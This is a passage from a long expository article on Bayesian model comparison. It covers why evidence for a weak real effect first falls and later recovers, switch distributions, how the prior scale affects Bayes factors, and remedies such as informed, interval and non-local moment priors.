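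Van der Pas and Grünwald showed that the switch distribution comes much closer to the optimum. They analysed a simplified version for two nested models, which can switch from the null model to the flexible one only once, at observation 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. This version's worst-case loss at a single sample size exceeds the best possible by a factor of about ln(ln n), compared with ln n for Bayes factors. For a million observations, these factors are about 2.6 and 14, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't fix. A penalty that grows like ln(ln n) also appears to be about the smallest that allows consistency. *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence* (2026) cites proofs of this for one family of mixture models and for choosing the order of a Markov chain, but its own theorem uses a BIC-type penalty of ½ ln n.

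The simplified version also keeps a useful property of Bayes factors. If the null model specifies the distribution completely, as the fair coin model does, the probability that the evidence against a true null ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher keeps collecting data. AIC does not provide this guarantee. For null models with free parameters, Van der Pas and Grünwald could prove only a much weaker version of it.

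### How much switching helps in practice

In one of the 2011 paper's simulations, the true curve was a cubic polynomial, and the methods could use polynomials of degree 0 to 6. Over 1,000 observations, AIC had the smallest total loss, followed by the faster versions of the switch distribution, with BIC and Bayesian averaging last. But AIC did worst over roughly the first 100 observations and kept choosing degrees above three. All the total losses were small, at about 20 bits.

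The differences were larger when the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial matches exactly. After about 300 observations, AIC and the switch distribution chose polynomials of similar degree, while BIC and Bayesian averaging favoured much lower degrees.

The gain from switching is small when the deficit is small. In the example with an effect of 0.1 and τ = 1, the average deficit never exceeds 1.3 on the natural log scale. If the evidence followed its average path, the two-model version with the prior that van der Pas and Grünwald give as an example would reach even odds after about 460 measurements, compared with 530 without switching. The prior spreads its probability over many possible switching times, which uses up most of the gain. Switching helps far more when the flexible model has thousands of extra parameters.

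The theorems also don't cover problems in which the number of models grows exponentially with the sample size, such as choosing among all subsets of the variables in a regression. The strongest results on prediction assume independent observations, but the characters in a novel's text are not independent. These results also concern averages over models, and nobody had proved that using only the most probable model would do as well, although in both novels it scored only a few bits worse than the average. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a review of statistical methods based on data compression, accordingly describes the dilemma as "almost" solved.

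Other researchers have applied the idea to data compression and machine learning. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) uses it to compress data, with a switching probability that falls as 1/t. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) uses switching to measure how well neural networks of different sizes compress a set of labels, though switching made little difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) switches between small and large prediction models to judge how useful a neural network's internal representations are.

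Recent theoretical work has mostly concerned the limits of consistent methods. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends Yang's result to the choice between one and two components in a mixture, such as when a population may contain two hidden groups. There too, the worst-case error of any consistent method exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows without limit.

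## Is the initial fall a mistake?

When an effect is real, evidence that moves towards "no effect" seems to be going the wrong way. Whether this is a mistake depends on how common such weak effects are, and the flexible model's prior already contains an assumption about how common they are.

### When effects follow the prior

So far the true effect has had one fixed value, such as 0.1. If researchers instead study many effects whose sizes follow the flexible model's prior, the average log Bayes factor in favour of the flexible model never falls as data accumulate.

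The proof uses relative entropy, another name for the divergence between two distributions P and Q, which is the average of ln(P/Q) when the data come from P. This average can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the average of ln(Q/P) is at most the average of Q/P, minus 1. The average of Q/P under P is the sum of Q's probabilities, which is at most 1. So the average of ln(Q/P) is at most zero, and the average of ln(P/Q) is at least zero.

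The rest is the chain rule for relative entropy:

1. Each new observation adds the log ratio of the two models' forecasts to log BF10.
2. If the data come from the flexible model, with effects that follow its prior, the next observation follows that model's forecast. Whatever the earlier data were, the average of the added term is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, which is at least zero.
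3. Averaging over the earlier data keeps it at least zero.

For the normal measurements, δ² averages τ², so z² averages 1 + nτ². Putting this into the formula for log BF10 gives

average log BF10 = ½ [nτ² − ln(1 + nτ²)].

With τ = 1 this is 0.15 after one measurement, 3.8 after ten and 46.7 after 98. But for an effect of 0.1, the average is lowest at 98 measurements, where it is −1.3. The next table, for 98 measurements and τ = 1, shows how both can be true.

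| True effect | Average log BF10 | Average change from the next measurement | Prior probability of an effect this small or smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.7 | −0.004 | 4% |
| 0.1 | −1.3 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.015 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | +0.12 | 38% |
| 1 | 46.7 | +0.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 192 | +2.0 | 95% |

The evidence for an effect is still falling only if the effect is smaller than 0.1, and then by at most 0.005 per measurement. For an effect of 1, the evidence rises by about a hundred times that much per measurement.

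### Turing's theorem

Large effects dominate that average, so it is a poor guide to how often the evidence misleads. A second theorem, which Good attributed to Turing, deals with this directly. If the flexible model is true, the average value of BF01 is exactly 1 at every sample size. Okada (2026) gives a short general proof in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*. If p0 and p1 are the probabilities that the null and flexible models give to a data set, then BF01 is p0/p1, and its average under the flexible model is the sum of (p0/p1) × p1 over all possible data sets. The p1 cancels, leaving the sum of p0, which is 1.

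In the coin example, all 101 possible counts of heads in a hundred tosses are equally probable under the flexible model. BF01 is 8.0 for 50 heads, 4.9 for 55 and practically zero for 80, and its average over all 101 counts is 1.

The Bayes factor for a false model averages 1, the value that favours neither side, but its distribution is skewed. A few samples with BF01 of 5 or 8 balance a great many near zero.

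The theorem limits how often BF01 can be misleading. If BF01 were k or more in over 1/k of samples, those samples alone would push its average above 1. So at any sample size, the chance that BF01 is k or more is at most 1/k. For the coin, BF01 is above 3 for the fifteen counts from 43 to 57, which together have a probability of 15%, well under the limit of 33%. The limit also holds for a researcher who checks BF01 after every observation. Whatever the earlier data, the next observation leaves BF01 unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k.

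*B-B plot* (2026) goes further and treats each value of the Bayes factor separately. A BF01 of 5 occurs five times as often under the null model as under the flexible one, and in general a BF01 of k occurs k times as often. If the two models are equally likely beforehand and real effects follow the prior, the null is therefore true in five out of six cases where BF01 is 5.

### Where the misleading studies come from

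With 98 measurements and τ = 1, 71% of studies of an effect of 0.1 give a BF01 above 3, compared with only 12% when averaged over all effects under the prior. The average is lower because a normal prior with τ = 1 gives only about 8% probability to effects between −0.1 and 0.1. These rare effects produce about half of all the misleading studies, and an effect of 0.5 produces almost none.

Effects even closer to zero don't upset this balance. At the low point, an effect ten times smaller produces false odds about ten times as large, but the prior gives effects that small a tenth as much probability.

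So the 71% and the 12% are both correct answers to different questions. If effects follow the prior, a BF01 above 3 is about seven times as common when there is no effect as when there is one, compared with 1.2 times if the only alternative is an effect of exactly 0.1.

De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, call the two cases "prior calibration" and "strong calibration". They compare posterior odds to weather forecasts, which are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. To test this, they simulated thousands of experiments under each of two models and checked whether experiments with posterior odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 came from the two models in that ratio. When they drew the effect from the prior, the odds matched. When they fixed it at 0.3, the odds were slightly off with ten observations and much further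 off when sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25.

De Heide and Grünwald think this matters because few researchers believe their own priors. They give the example of the standard Cauchy prior, a common default with heavier tails than the normal. For a fertiliser used on corn two metres tall, with a standard deviation of one metre, this prior gives a chance of more than 1 in 20 that the fertiliser adds six metres or more. Another default, for a coin's probability of heads, puts ten times as much probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin is in the first range and loses 100 cents if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior for testing whether they would take the bet, and most said no.

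This considerably weakens the defence of the initial fall. The theorems hold for any prior, but they guarantee few misleading results only when the prior resembles the effects that actually occur.

### An outcome that should never happen

Van Erven and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue against Bayesian averaging. What they call the no-hypercompression inequality is the 1/k limit expressed in bits. If data come from one distribution, the chance that another distribution makes them at least 2^k times as probable is at most 2^(−k). On *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, the switch distribution beat Bayesian averaging by about 40,000 bits, roughly the lead that the second-order chain had to make up. Someone who averages over the two chains must therefore give such an outcome a probability of at most about 2^(−40,000).

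Neither chain can explain the pattern. If the second-order chain and its prior were right, the first-order chain would have had at most a 2^(−40,000) chance of getting so far ahead. If the first-order chain were right, the second-order chain would have had at most the same chance of catching up afterwards. These bounds hold whatever prior odds are chosen between the two chains.

Yet van Erven and colleagues write that in practice "this happens all the time". *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018), which proposes a way of training neural networks, says that larger models typically need more data and that Bayesian averaging is then slow to use them. Nicolas Chopin and Christian Robert, commenting on the journal article by van Erven and colleagues, compared three models of financial volatility on real data and remarked that complex models often need more time to show their advantage. These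 are impressions from practice, and none of these researchers counted how often it happens.

The argument is also much weaker for small falls. At 55 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin is ahead by 4.9 to 1. By the theorem, the chance of a lead this large is at most about one in five if the flexible model is true, which is not a low enough limit to make the lead surprising.

### Replace the prior, or live with it?

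Some Bayesians replied to van Erven and colleagues that this was a case of "garbage in, garbage out". They argued that if an outcome was practically impossible under the models and priors, then those models and priors were wrong, and the remedy is to find better ones and go on averaging as before. Van Erven and colleagues agree that something must have been wrong, since Oscar Wilde's text was not generated by a Markov chain, and that people should use better models when they have them. But they think that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that a "hurried practitioner" is better off making the best use of imperfect models than searching indefinitely for perfect ones.

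So both sides accept that the reversal refutes the combination of models and priors, and they disagree only about what to do next. The best evidence comes from *Discussion on the paper*, by Iain Murray, who also tested MacKay's figure with Ghahramani. He first separated the model from its prior by using text that a second-order chain with the statistics of English really had generated. The second-order model still predicted worse initially, even though its structure was exactly right, so the fault lay in the uniform prior. Under that prior, learning which letters follow "th" does not change the model's predictions about which letters follow "sh".

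Murray then ran a smoothed second-order model, which uses statistics from shorter contexts for rare pairs, on the text of *Alice*. After the first few characters it beat both original chains, and the catch-up disappeared. It also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits, whereas switching had gained only about 7,200 over ordinary averaging.

For *Alice*, then, replacing the prior was clearly the better remedy. But researchers had been working on language models for decades, and Murray concedes that the catch-up may be hard to avoid in less explored fields. There, van Erven and colleagues seem to me essentially right that switching has little downside and protects against a bad prior that nobody yet knows how to improve.

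The two remedies also overlap. In ordinary averaging, the prior gives probability 1 to one of the listed models being exactly true. Van Erven and colleagues suggest thinking of the switch distribution as an unusual prior without that assumption, so adopting it is a way of replacing the prior. Chopin and Robert would prefer a change-point model, in which the source of the data changes at some moment. That would suit data whose source does change, but a novel's source stays the same, and a second-order chain that learnt only from the text after the change point would lose the 100,000 characters it needs to predict well.

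### What repeated falls would show

A single initial fall is weak evidence against a prior. With any normal prior centred on zero, about half of all effects produce some fall on average. With τ = 1, about one in eight real effects gives a BF01 above 3 at 98 measurements.

Repetition changes this, because Bayes factors from independent studies multiply. If the effects follow the prior, the product of their BF01 values also averages 1, so the 1/k limit applies to the product. Suppose ten effects in one field each had a BF01 of 3.7 at 98 measurements, but all proved real in later, larger studies. The product is about 480,000, and the chance of one that large is at most 1 in 480,000. Even if only six of the ten had a BF01 above 3, the probability would be about 1 in 2,000.

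The novels are an extreme case of this. The second-order chain for *Alice* has a separate uniform prior for each of 7,056 pairs of characters, and its largest deficit, 7,200 bits, is about one bit per pair. A one-bit deficit on a single pair would be negligible evidence against the prior, but thousands of them together rule it out.

The count of initial falls has to include every effect the field has tested. Large effects show up in small studies, and researchers then have little reason to collect more data, so very large studies mostly cover weak effects. Those effects would show many initial falls even if the prior described the whole field well. Effects that never recover aren't evidence against the prior either, because the null model may be true for them.

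If the falls are still too frequent after a full count, the prior is too wide for that field. It gives too much probability to large effects and too little to the small ones that researchers keep finding. For an effect of 0.1, a prior with τ = 0.1 makes a typical sample of 98 measurements about four times as probable as a prior with τ = 1 does. Data on ten such effects would together favour the narrower prior by more than a million to one.

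## How much depends on the prior for the size of the effect?

Researchers rarely know in advance how large a real effect would be, so the prior scale τ is partly a guess. The next table shows how the average evidence changes with τ for normal measurements when the true effect is 0.1. As before, the odds are averaged on the log scale and then converted back.

| Prior scale (τ) | Measurements at the low point | Odds for the null at the low point | Measurements to get back to even | Measurements to reach 10 to 1 for the effect |
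|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no fall | – | – | 660 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1.05 | 100 | 730 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 1.95 | 355 | 910 |
| 1 | 98 | 3.7 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 5 | 100 | 18 | 900 | 1,410 |

The fall is too small to notice with τ = 0.2, but with τ = 5 a researcher who stops at 100 measurements should expect odds of about 18 to 1 against the effect, even though it is real.

The last column varies much less. In any large sample, multiplying τ by five multiplies the odds for the null by about five. On the log scale this is a constant shift of 1.6, which about 350 extra measurements make up for if the effect is 0.1. The choice of τ therefore always affects the Bayes factor, but enough data will outweigh it.

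A narrow prior has drawbacks too. If the true effect is 0.5, the average evidence takes 54 measurements to reach 10 to 1 with τ = 0.1, compared with 29 with τ = 1. If there is no effect, a thousand measurements favour the null model by only 2.1 to 1 on average with τ = 0.1, compared with 19 to 1 with τ = 1 and 96 to 1 with τ = 5. With a narrow prior, the two models make nearly the same predictions, as with Fowlie's cubic law.

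### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A result that is just significant at the 5% level, with z = 1.96, favours the null model more strongly when it comes from a larger sample. With τ = 1, BF01 is 1.5 for 100 measurements, 15 for 10,000 and 147 for a million, although a significance test rejects the null model with the same p-value each time. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, who noticed the problem in 1935, and Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957.

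Maurice Bartlett made a related point about the width of the prior in the same year. With z still at 1.96 and n at 100, BF01 is 1.5 for τ = 1, 15 for τ = 10 and 147 for τ = 100. These are the same numbers as before because n and τ enter the formula only through the product nτ². By widening the prior, a researcher can make the odds for the null model as large as they like, whatever the data. A completely flat prior over an infinite range is worse still, because its height is an arbitrary constant, which makes the Bayes factor arbitrary too. Very wide priors do little harm when we estimate a parameter, so people often use them, but Marrelec and Giron strongly advise against them for comparing models.

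The initial fall has a different cause from the paradox, although both involve a growing sample. The paradox holds z fixed, so the observed effect is smaller in each larger sample. In the initial fall, the true effect is fixed and z grows. For an effect of 0.1, z is about 1 after 100 measurements and about 10 after 10,000, by which time the null model would have the lower marginal likelihood under any reasonable prior.

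Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, use this difference to argue that the paradox is harmless, because the p-value in a real experiment doesn't stay fixed as data accumulate. They conclude that a true conflict between the two methods becomes vanishingly unlikely in large samples. The formulas support this when the effect is real. With τ = 1 and an effect of 0.1, the significance test rejects the null model while the Bayes factor favours it in about 4% of samples of 98, 22% of samples of 600, 4% of samples of 2,000 and almost none of 4,000. If there is no effect, however, the conflict persists. A 5% test rejects the null model in 5% of samples of any size, and in large samples the Bayes factor correctly favours the null model in nearly all of these.

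They also discuss an experiment from 1987 in which a person tried to influence a random event generator by thought. Out of 104,490,000 trials, 52,263,470 were successes, or 50.018%. The p-value is about 0.0003, yet with a standard prior on the success rate the Bayes factor favours pure chance by about 19 to 1. If the share of successes stayed the same for another 104 million trials, the Bayes factor would instead favour an effect by about 26 to 1.

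Ormerod and colleagues propose "cake priors", which become infinitely wide in both models at rates chosen so that the troublesome constants cancel. In their examples, the result equals or is very close to a difference in BIC. This removes the arbitrariness but leaves the initial fall, because BIC gives almost the same result as a prior with τ = 1.

### The dispute over the default test

Many researchers use their software's default value of τ. The most common example is the default Bayesian t-test in BayesFactor, a package for the statistical language R. It compares the null model with a flexible model that has a standard prior on the effect size d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviations. In a post on the Data Colada blog, *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, Simonsohn (2015) argued that the test in effect compares a zero effect with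 a "biggish" one, and so favours zero when the effect is small.

Simonsohn describes the default prior first as a normal distribution with a scale of 1 and then, in a footnote, as a normal with a scale of 0.707. According to Debian's *ttestBF.Rd*, the help file for the software, it is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of √2/2, or about 0.707. The scale used to be 1, but the developers reduced it because that gave too much weight to large effects. The default still puts half its probability on effects larger than 0.707 in either direction. About 30% is on effects beyond 1.41, compared with 5% for a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.707. For a tiny effect in a large sample, only the prior's height near zero matters. The Cauchy is about a fifth lower there than that normal, which raises the odds for the null model by about 25%. Calling the prior normal therefore makes little difference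 to Simonsohn's argument. For an effect of 0.1, the default prior behaves much like a normal prior with τ = 0.89, and the average evidence falls to about 3.3 to 1 for the null model.

Simonsohn simulated studies that each had a 50% chance of a significant result. When the true effect was 0.64, the Bayesian test wrongly supported the null model, by at least 3 to 1, in about 5% of studies. When the true effect was 0.28, this happened about five times as often. He noted that the test's results became more decisive and more often wrong as the samples grew.

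The samples grew in this simulation only because the effects shrank. To keep a 50% chance of significance with two groups, a study needs about 20 people per group for an effect of 0.64 and about 100 for an effect of 0.28. The average z is therefore about 2 in both cases, which makes this a version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For a fixed effect size, more data would have helped. With an effect of 0.28, the evidence for it is weakest at 20 to 25 people per group, so a study with 100 per group is well past that point. If Simonsohn had doubled those groups to 200, the share of studies that wrongly supported the null would have dropped from nearly a quarter to about 9%.

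His second example is a Facebook experiment in which seeing pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The p-value is 0.02, but the default test favours no effect by 35 to 1. This effect is about a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the default prior gives only about 1% probability to effects that small. The 35 to 1 ratio is correct for comparing no effect with an effect that is probably large, but people studying turnout would not want to make that comparison.

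Simonsohn's broader complaint is that researchers write that the data "support the null" when the data support it only relative to one mathematically convenient alternative.

He sent a draft to three Bayesians and summarised their replies in the post. Andrew Gelman agreed completely, but pointed out that many Bayesians never calculate Bayes factors. Jeff Rouder, one of the designers of the default test, stressed that researchers don't know beforehand whether an effect exists, so a method should be judged both on cases where there is an effect and on cases where there isn't. Rouder also said that science needs to test specific predictions. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers suggested that critics of the test use a different prior.

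The BayesFactor blog's *Bayes factor t tests, part 2* (2014) had already defended this sensitivity to the prior on the grounds that "a hypothesis that predicts everything predicts nothing". As the prior's scale approaches zero, the Bayes factor approaches 1, and as the scale grows without limit, so does the Bayes factor in favour of the null model. The post's example is an experiment in which 35 of 78 people received extra visual information before looking at a hidden three-dimensional image. The p-value is 0.023 and the default Bayes factor is 2.3 in favour of an effect. The evidence for an effect remained weak at best when the scale was varied by a factor of about 16. But the observed effect there is 0.53, close to the scales compared, whereas for the Facebook study the odds for the null model are almost exactly proportional to the scale.

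According to the blog Crystal Prison Zone, Simonsohn's own suggestion was to compare the null model with the smallest effect that anyone would care about, which would depend on the subject. The blog objected that the two models would then be nearly indistinguishable and a study might need hundreds of thousands of observations. This is right for very small effects. If the alternative is an effect of exactly 0.01 and that is the true effect, the average evidence reaches 10 to 1 only after about 92,000 people per group. If both are exactly 0.1, it takes only 460 measurements in a single sample, and the evidence for the effect does not fall at first, because no parameter has to be estimated. The greater danger is choosing the wrong size. If the alternative is an effect of 0.1 and the true effect is below 0.05, the truth is closer to zero than to 0.1, and the evidence for the null model grows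 without limit as the sample grows.

The two sides disagree most about what the test is for. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack criticised a study of whether side-to-side eye movements improve memory for having only a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Crystal Prison Zone replied that the researcher who believed in the effect had agreed beforehand on what his theory predicted, and that the data favoured no effect over that prediction by 10 to 1. This is a good reply for a study that tests a definite prediction, but it doesn't defend the users Simonsohn had in mind, who leave the default prior unchanged and report that there is no effect.

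Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker proposed in 2016 that researchers choose the prior's scale by how often the resulting Bayes factors would be misleading in repeated studies. Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder replied that nobody should use Bayes factors calibrated in this way.

### Ten studies of precognition

Schimmack's 2015 critique on his Replication Index blog, *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data*, explains that when the true effect is smaller than the prior's scale, Bayes factors in the default test may at first favour the null model and then favour the alternative as the sample grows.

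Schimmack used ten experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show that people can sense future events. Wagenmakers and colleagues had reanalysed them one at a time, using a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1. Three experiments favoured the null model by more than 3 to 1, one favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, and six were inconclusive. When Schimmack analysed all ten together, the Bayes factor favoured an effect by at least 16 million to 1.

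The formulas for normal measurements reproduce this. The effects were typically about 0.2, in samples of 50 to 150 people. With τ = 1 and an effect of 0.2, the average evidence returns to even at 89 measurements, so single studies of this size should be mostly inconclusive. Ten studies of 100 people, pooled into one sample of 1,000, should favour the effect by about 25 million to 1.

Multiplying the ten separate Bayes factors would be a mistake, and would give only about 5 to 1. All ten studies concern the same effect, so each analysis should start from what the earlier ones showed. Instead, each starts from the original prior, which divides its Bayes factor by about 10. Together these ten penalties divide the product by about ten billion, whereas the single penalty for the pooled sample is about 32.

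The figure of 16 million is still poor evidence for precognition. Neither model allows for researchers reporting favourable analyses and leaving out others, and even a small bias of this kind looks like a small effect. Pooling the studies overcomes the initial fall, but it makes the result more sensitive to any error they share.

### Informed priors

The most direct remedy is to use a prior that describes the effects people in the field expect. Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests*, extended the default test to priors centred away from zero. They spent about an hour asking the social psychologist Suzanne Oosterwijk how large an effect she would expect if the "facial feedback" hypothesis were true. According to this hypothesis, cartoons seem funnier to people who hold a pen between their teeth, which makes them appear to smile. Her answers gave a bell-shaped prior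 centred on 0.35, with 95% of its probability between about 0.025 and 0.675.

Data from Oosterwijk's laboratory favoured the null model by 11.5 to 1 against this prior and by 8.7 to 1 against the default one. Gronau and colleagues then applied both priors to 593 significant t-tests from two psychology journals. The informed prior gave more evidence for an effect than the default whenever the observed effect fell within the range it made plausible, while the default generally gave more for larger effects.

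An informed prior also helps to confirm a true null model, given enough data. If two groups have exactly equal averages, the default prior gives more evidence for the null up to 82 people per group, and the informed prior gives more after that. The informed prior has a lower density at zero, so in large samples a result near zero counts more heavily against the model that uses it.

If the true effect is 0.1, which is smaller than the expert expected, the informed prior makes the fall in the evidence milder but doesn't remove it. A normal prior with the same centre and 95% range approximates the informed prior well. With it, the average evidence falls to 1.9 to 1 for the null model at about 98 measurements and returns to even at about 350. With τ = 1, it falls to 3.7 to 1 and returns to even at about 530. If the effect is 0.35, the evidence doesn't fall, and it reaches 10 to 1 against the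 null model after about 40 measurements instead of 65.

Experts can be wrong or biased, so Gronau and colleagues recommend publishing the prior before collecting data and repeating the analysis with other priors. Previous studies can also supply the prior. Gronau and colleagues reanalysed a replication of an experiment in which people's second guesses improved on their first. Using the original study's posterior as the prior raised the Bayes factor from 170 to about 900. But if the original study overestimated the effect, as small published studies often do, a prior taken from it will bring back the initial fall.

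### Null models that allow tiny effects

Another approach is to replace the point null with an interval null. Under a point null the effect is exactly zero, while under an interval null it is too small to matter, for example between −0.05 and 0.05. The BayesFactor package can test both. For the experiment with hidden images, it gave a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of effects above 0.2 over effects between 0 and 0.2.

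An interval null suits researchers who don't care about tiny effects. If an effect of 0.1 is negligible for their purpose and the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the evidence for the null model rises steadily as the sample grows, as it should.

If an effect of 0.1 does matter, an interval null makes the problem worse. Suppose the null model spreads its probability evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, and the flexible model uses a normal prior with τ = 1 but leaves out that range. When the true effect is 0.1, the average evidence shifts to about 5 to 1 in favour of the null model at around 150 measurements, and returns to even only at around 1,000. The null model now includes values closer to 0.1, so more data are needed to produce evidence against it.

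*A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) also notes that an ordinary prior puts a good deal of probability on effects that the interval null allows, so the null and alternative models overlap. To address this, the paper combines interval nulls with priors that give those effects little or no probability.

### Priors that leave out small effects

Non-local priors address the slow growth of evidence for a true null model, which Johnson and Rossell regarded as a flaw. A prior is "local" if its density is positive at zero effect, as with normal and Cauchy priors, and "non-local" if its density falls to zero there. Sandipan Pramanik and Valen Johnson, who proposed non-local priors for psychology, object that the default prior makes zero the most likely value of an effect that is supposed to be non-zero. The slow growth is also a practical problem.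 *Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose* explains that trials designed with local priors cannot stop early in favour of a true null model.

The simplest non-local prior is the moment prior, which multiplies a bell curve by the square of the effect. Its graph has two humps, at equal distances on either side of zero. Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde (2023), in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests*, give a formula for its Bayes factor. Let ω (omega) be the effect size at which the humps peak, and let v = nω²/2. Then

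BF10 = (1 + v)^(−3/2) × [1 + z²v/(1 + v)] × exp[ (z²/2) × v/(1 + v) ].

The formula for a normal prior has nτ² in place of v, a power of −1/2 and no middle factor. The log penalty under the moment prior therefore grows three times as fast with the sample size. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, generalise the moment prior to higher powers of the effect, which make the penalty grow faster still. As this power increases, the humps narrow, and in the limit the prior allows only the effects ω and −ω.

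The density of the inverse moment prior falls much more steeply than the moment prior's as the effect approaches zero. Datta and colleagues show that with this prior BF10 shrinks exponentially in √n when the null model is true. If 100 measurements average exactly zero, they favour the null model over an alternative with a normal prior (τ = 1) by 10 to 1, with a moment prior that peaks at ±0.5 by 50 to 1, and with an inverse moment prior that has the same peaks by about 1,200 to 1.

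The drawback appears when the effect is weak. The next table compares five priors when the true effect is 0.1, and also shows how strongly each one supports the null model when there is no effect.

| Prior on the effect | Odds for the null at the low point (measurements) | Measurements to get back to even | Odds for the null after 1,000 measurements if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, τ = 0.2 | 1.05 (50) | 100 | 3.9 |
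| Normal, τ = 1 | 3.7 (98) | 530 | 19 |
| Informed, centred on 0.35 | 1.9 (98) | 350 | 28 |
| Moment, peaks at ±0.2 | 1.4 (110) | 290 | 36 |
| Moment, peaks at ±0.5 | 10.5 (190) | 880 | 500 |

The moment prior that peaks at ±0.2 does better than the normal prior with τ = 1 in every column: it gives more support to a true null model, and the odds for the weak effect fall less. The moment prior that peaks at ±0.5 supports a true null model far more strongly, but a researcher with 190 measurements of a real effect of 0.1 should expect odds of about 10 to 1 against it. With an inverse moment prior that peaks at ±0.5, the average odds against the real effect reach roughly 900 to 1 at around 600 measurements and return to even only after about 3,000.

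A simulation by Marrelec and Giron shows the same trade-off for correlations. They compared a uniform prior on the correlation between two signals with priors that ruled out correlations within 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. With 200 pairs of observations, ruling out small correlations tended to shift the evidence towards independence when the true correlation was near zero. They report that this helped reject dependence when the signals were independent, and made little difference when the true correlation was in the allowed range.

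They plotted this comparison only for samples of 200 pairs, which can't show the fall, but a normal approximation can. For a true correlation of 0.1 and 200 pairs, the average odds for independence are about 2.5 to 1 with the uniform prior, 5 to 1 if the prior rules out correlations below 0.1, and 30 to 1 if it rules out those below 0.2. In the last case the evidence never comes to favour a correlation, however large the sample, because the predictions from a correlation of 0.1 are slightly closer to those from 0 than to those from 0.2. A moment prior is safer than one that excludes a range of small correlations, because it rules out only an effect of exactly zero, so with enough data the evidence will favour any real effect.

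*Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) found a similar problem in simulations with 50,000 repetitions. When an effect is near the null value but far enough from it for an ordinary Bayes factor to detect, the non-local prior "seems to penalize too much" and the test selects the simpler model.

Whether small effects should get so little prior probability depends on the subject. Klauer, Meyer-Grant and Kellen (2024), in *On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests*, propose replacing the default with priors that peak at a chosen effect size, partly because, like de Heide and Grünwald, they think a Cauchy prior gives too much probability to enormous effects. But they accept that for some questions the smallest effects are the most plausible. If extrasensory perception exists, it must be very weak, or somebody would have established it beyond doubt by now. A prior that peaks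 near zero is reasonable for such a question, though it should have much lighter tails than the default.

### Reporting a range of effect sizes

Because no single prior suits everyone, Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde propose reporting the Bayes factor for a range of priors. Their Bayes factor function is a curve that shows BF10 for moment priors that peak at different effect sizes ω. Readers can look up BF10 at the effect size they consider plausible.

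Their first example is a sample of 100 with z = 2. The Bayes factor peaks at 2.9 in favour of an effect, for a prior centred on ±0.15. It drops below 1 for priors centred on effects larger than 0.4, and beyond 0.8 it favours the null model by more than 5 to 1. A normal prior with τ = 1 gives a single Bayes factor of 0.72 for the same data, which doesn't show how much the result varies with the prior.

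Another example uses data from 707 patients with stomach cancer. Earlier researchers had calculated a Bayes factor of about 3 for a link between blood type and the site of the tumour. The curve also peaks at about 3, but at an effect size of only 0.035. For an effect size of 0.2, which social and medical scientists usually call small, the data favour no link by more than 400 to 1.

A curve is especially useful for a weak effect. Suppose the measurements average exactly 0.1, first in a sample of 100 and then in a sample of 1,000:

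| Effect size at which the prior peaks (ω) | 100 measurements | 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 for the null | 41 to 1 for the effect |
| 0.2 | 2.2 to 1 for the null | 13 to 1 for the effect |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 for the null | 1.1 to 1 for the effect |
| 0.8 | 59 to 1 for the null | 3.6 to 1 for the null |

After 100 measurements, the data are strong evidence against effects of around 0.5 but almost no evidence for or against effects of around 0.1. Reporting only the 16 to 1 result would seem to show that there is no effect, but the full column shows that the sample is too small to detect a weak one. After 1,000 measurements, the prior that peaks at 0.1 gives strong odds for the effect, while the prior that peaks at 0.8 still gives odds in favour of the null model.

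Datta and colleagues compared several families of priors by the average probability each gives to the true model. Non-local priors did clearly better than normal and Cauchy priors when they allowed for fairly large effects, such as 0.5 in a sample of 100. With narrower priors, no family gave convincing evidence for the true model. However, this average assumes that real effects follow the prior being tested, so it gives little weight to the weak effects that produce the longest falls.

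Johnson and colleagues note that the highest point of the curve depends on choosing the prior after seeing the data. The Bayes factor approaches 1 as ω approaches zero, whatever the data, so the highest point can never favour the null model. A researcher who always reported it would be back to choosing models by their best fit. A reader who wants posterior odds still has to decide which effect sizes were plausible before seeing the data.

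## Does the penalty pick out simple theories, or the ones that predict best?

Advocates of the Bayesian razor claim that it justifies preferring simple theories. They also make a different claim, that the model with the higher marginal likelihood will predict new data better.

### Even odds are not neutral

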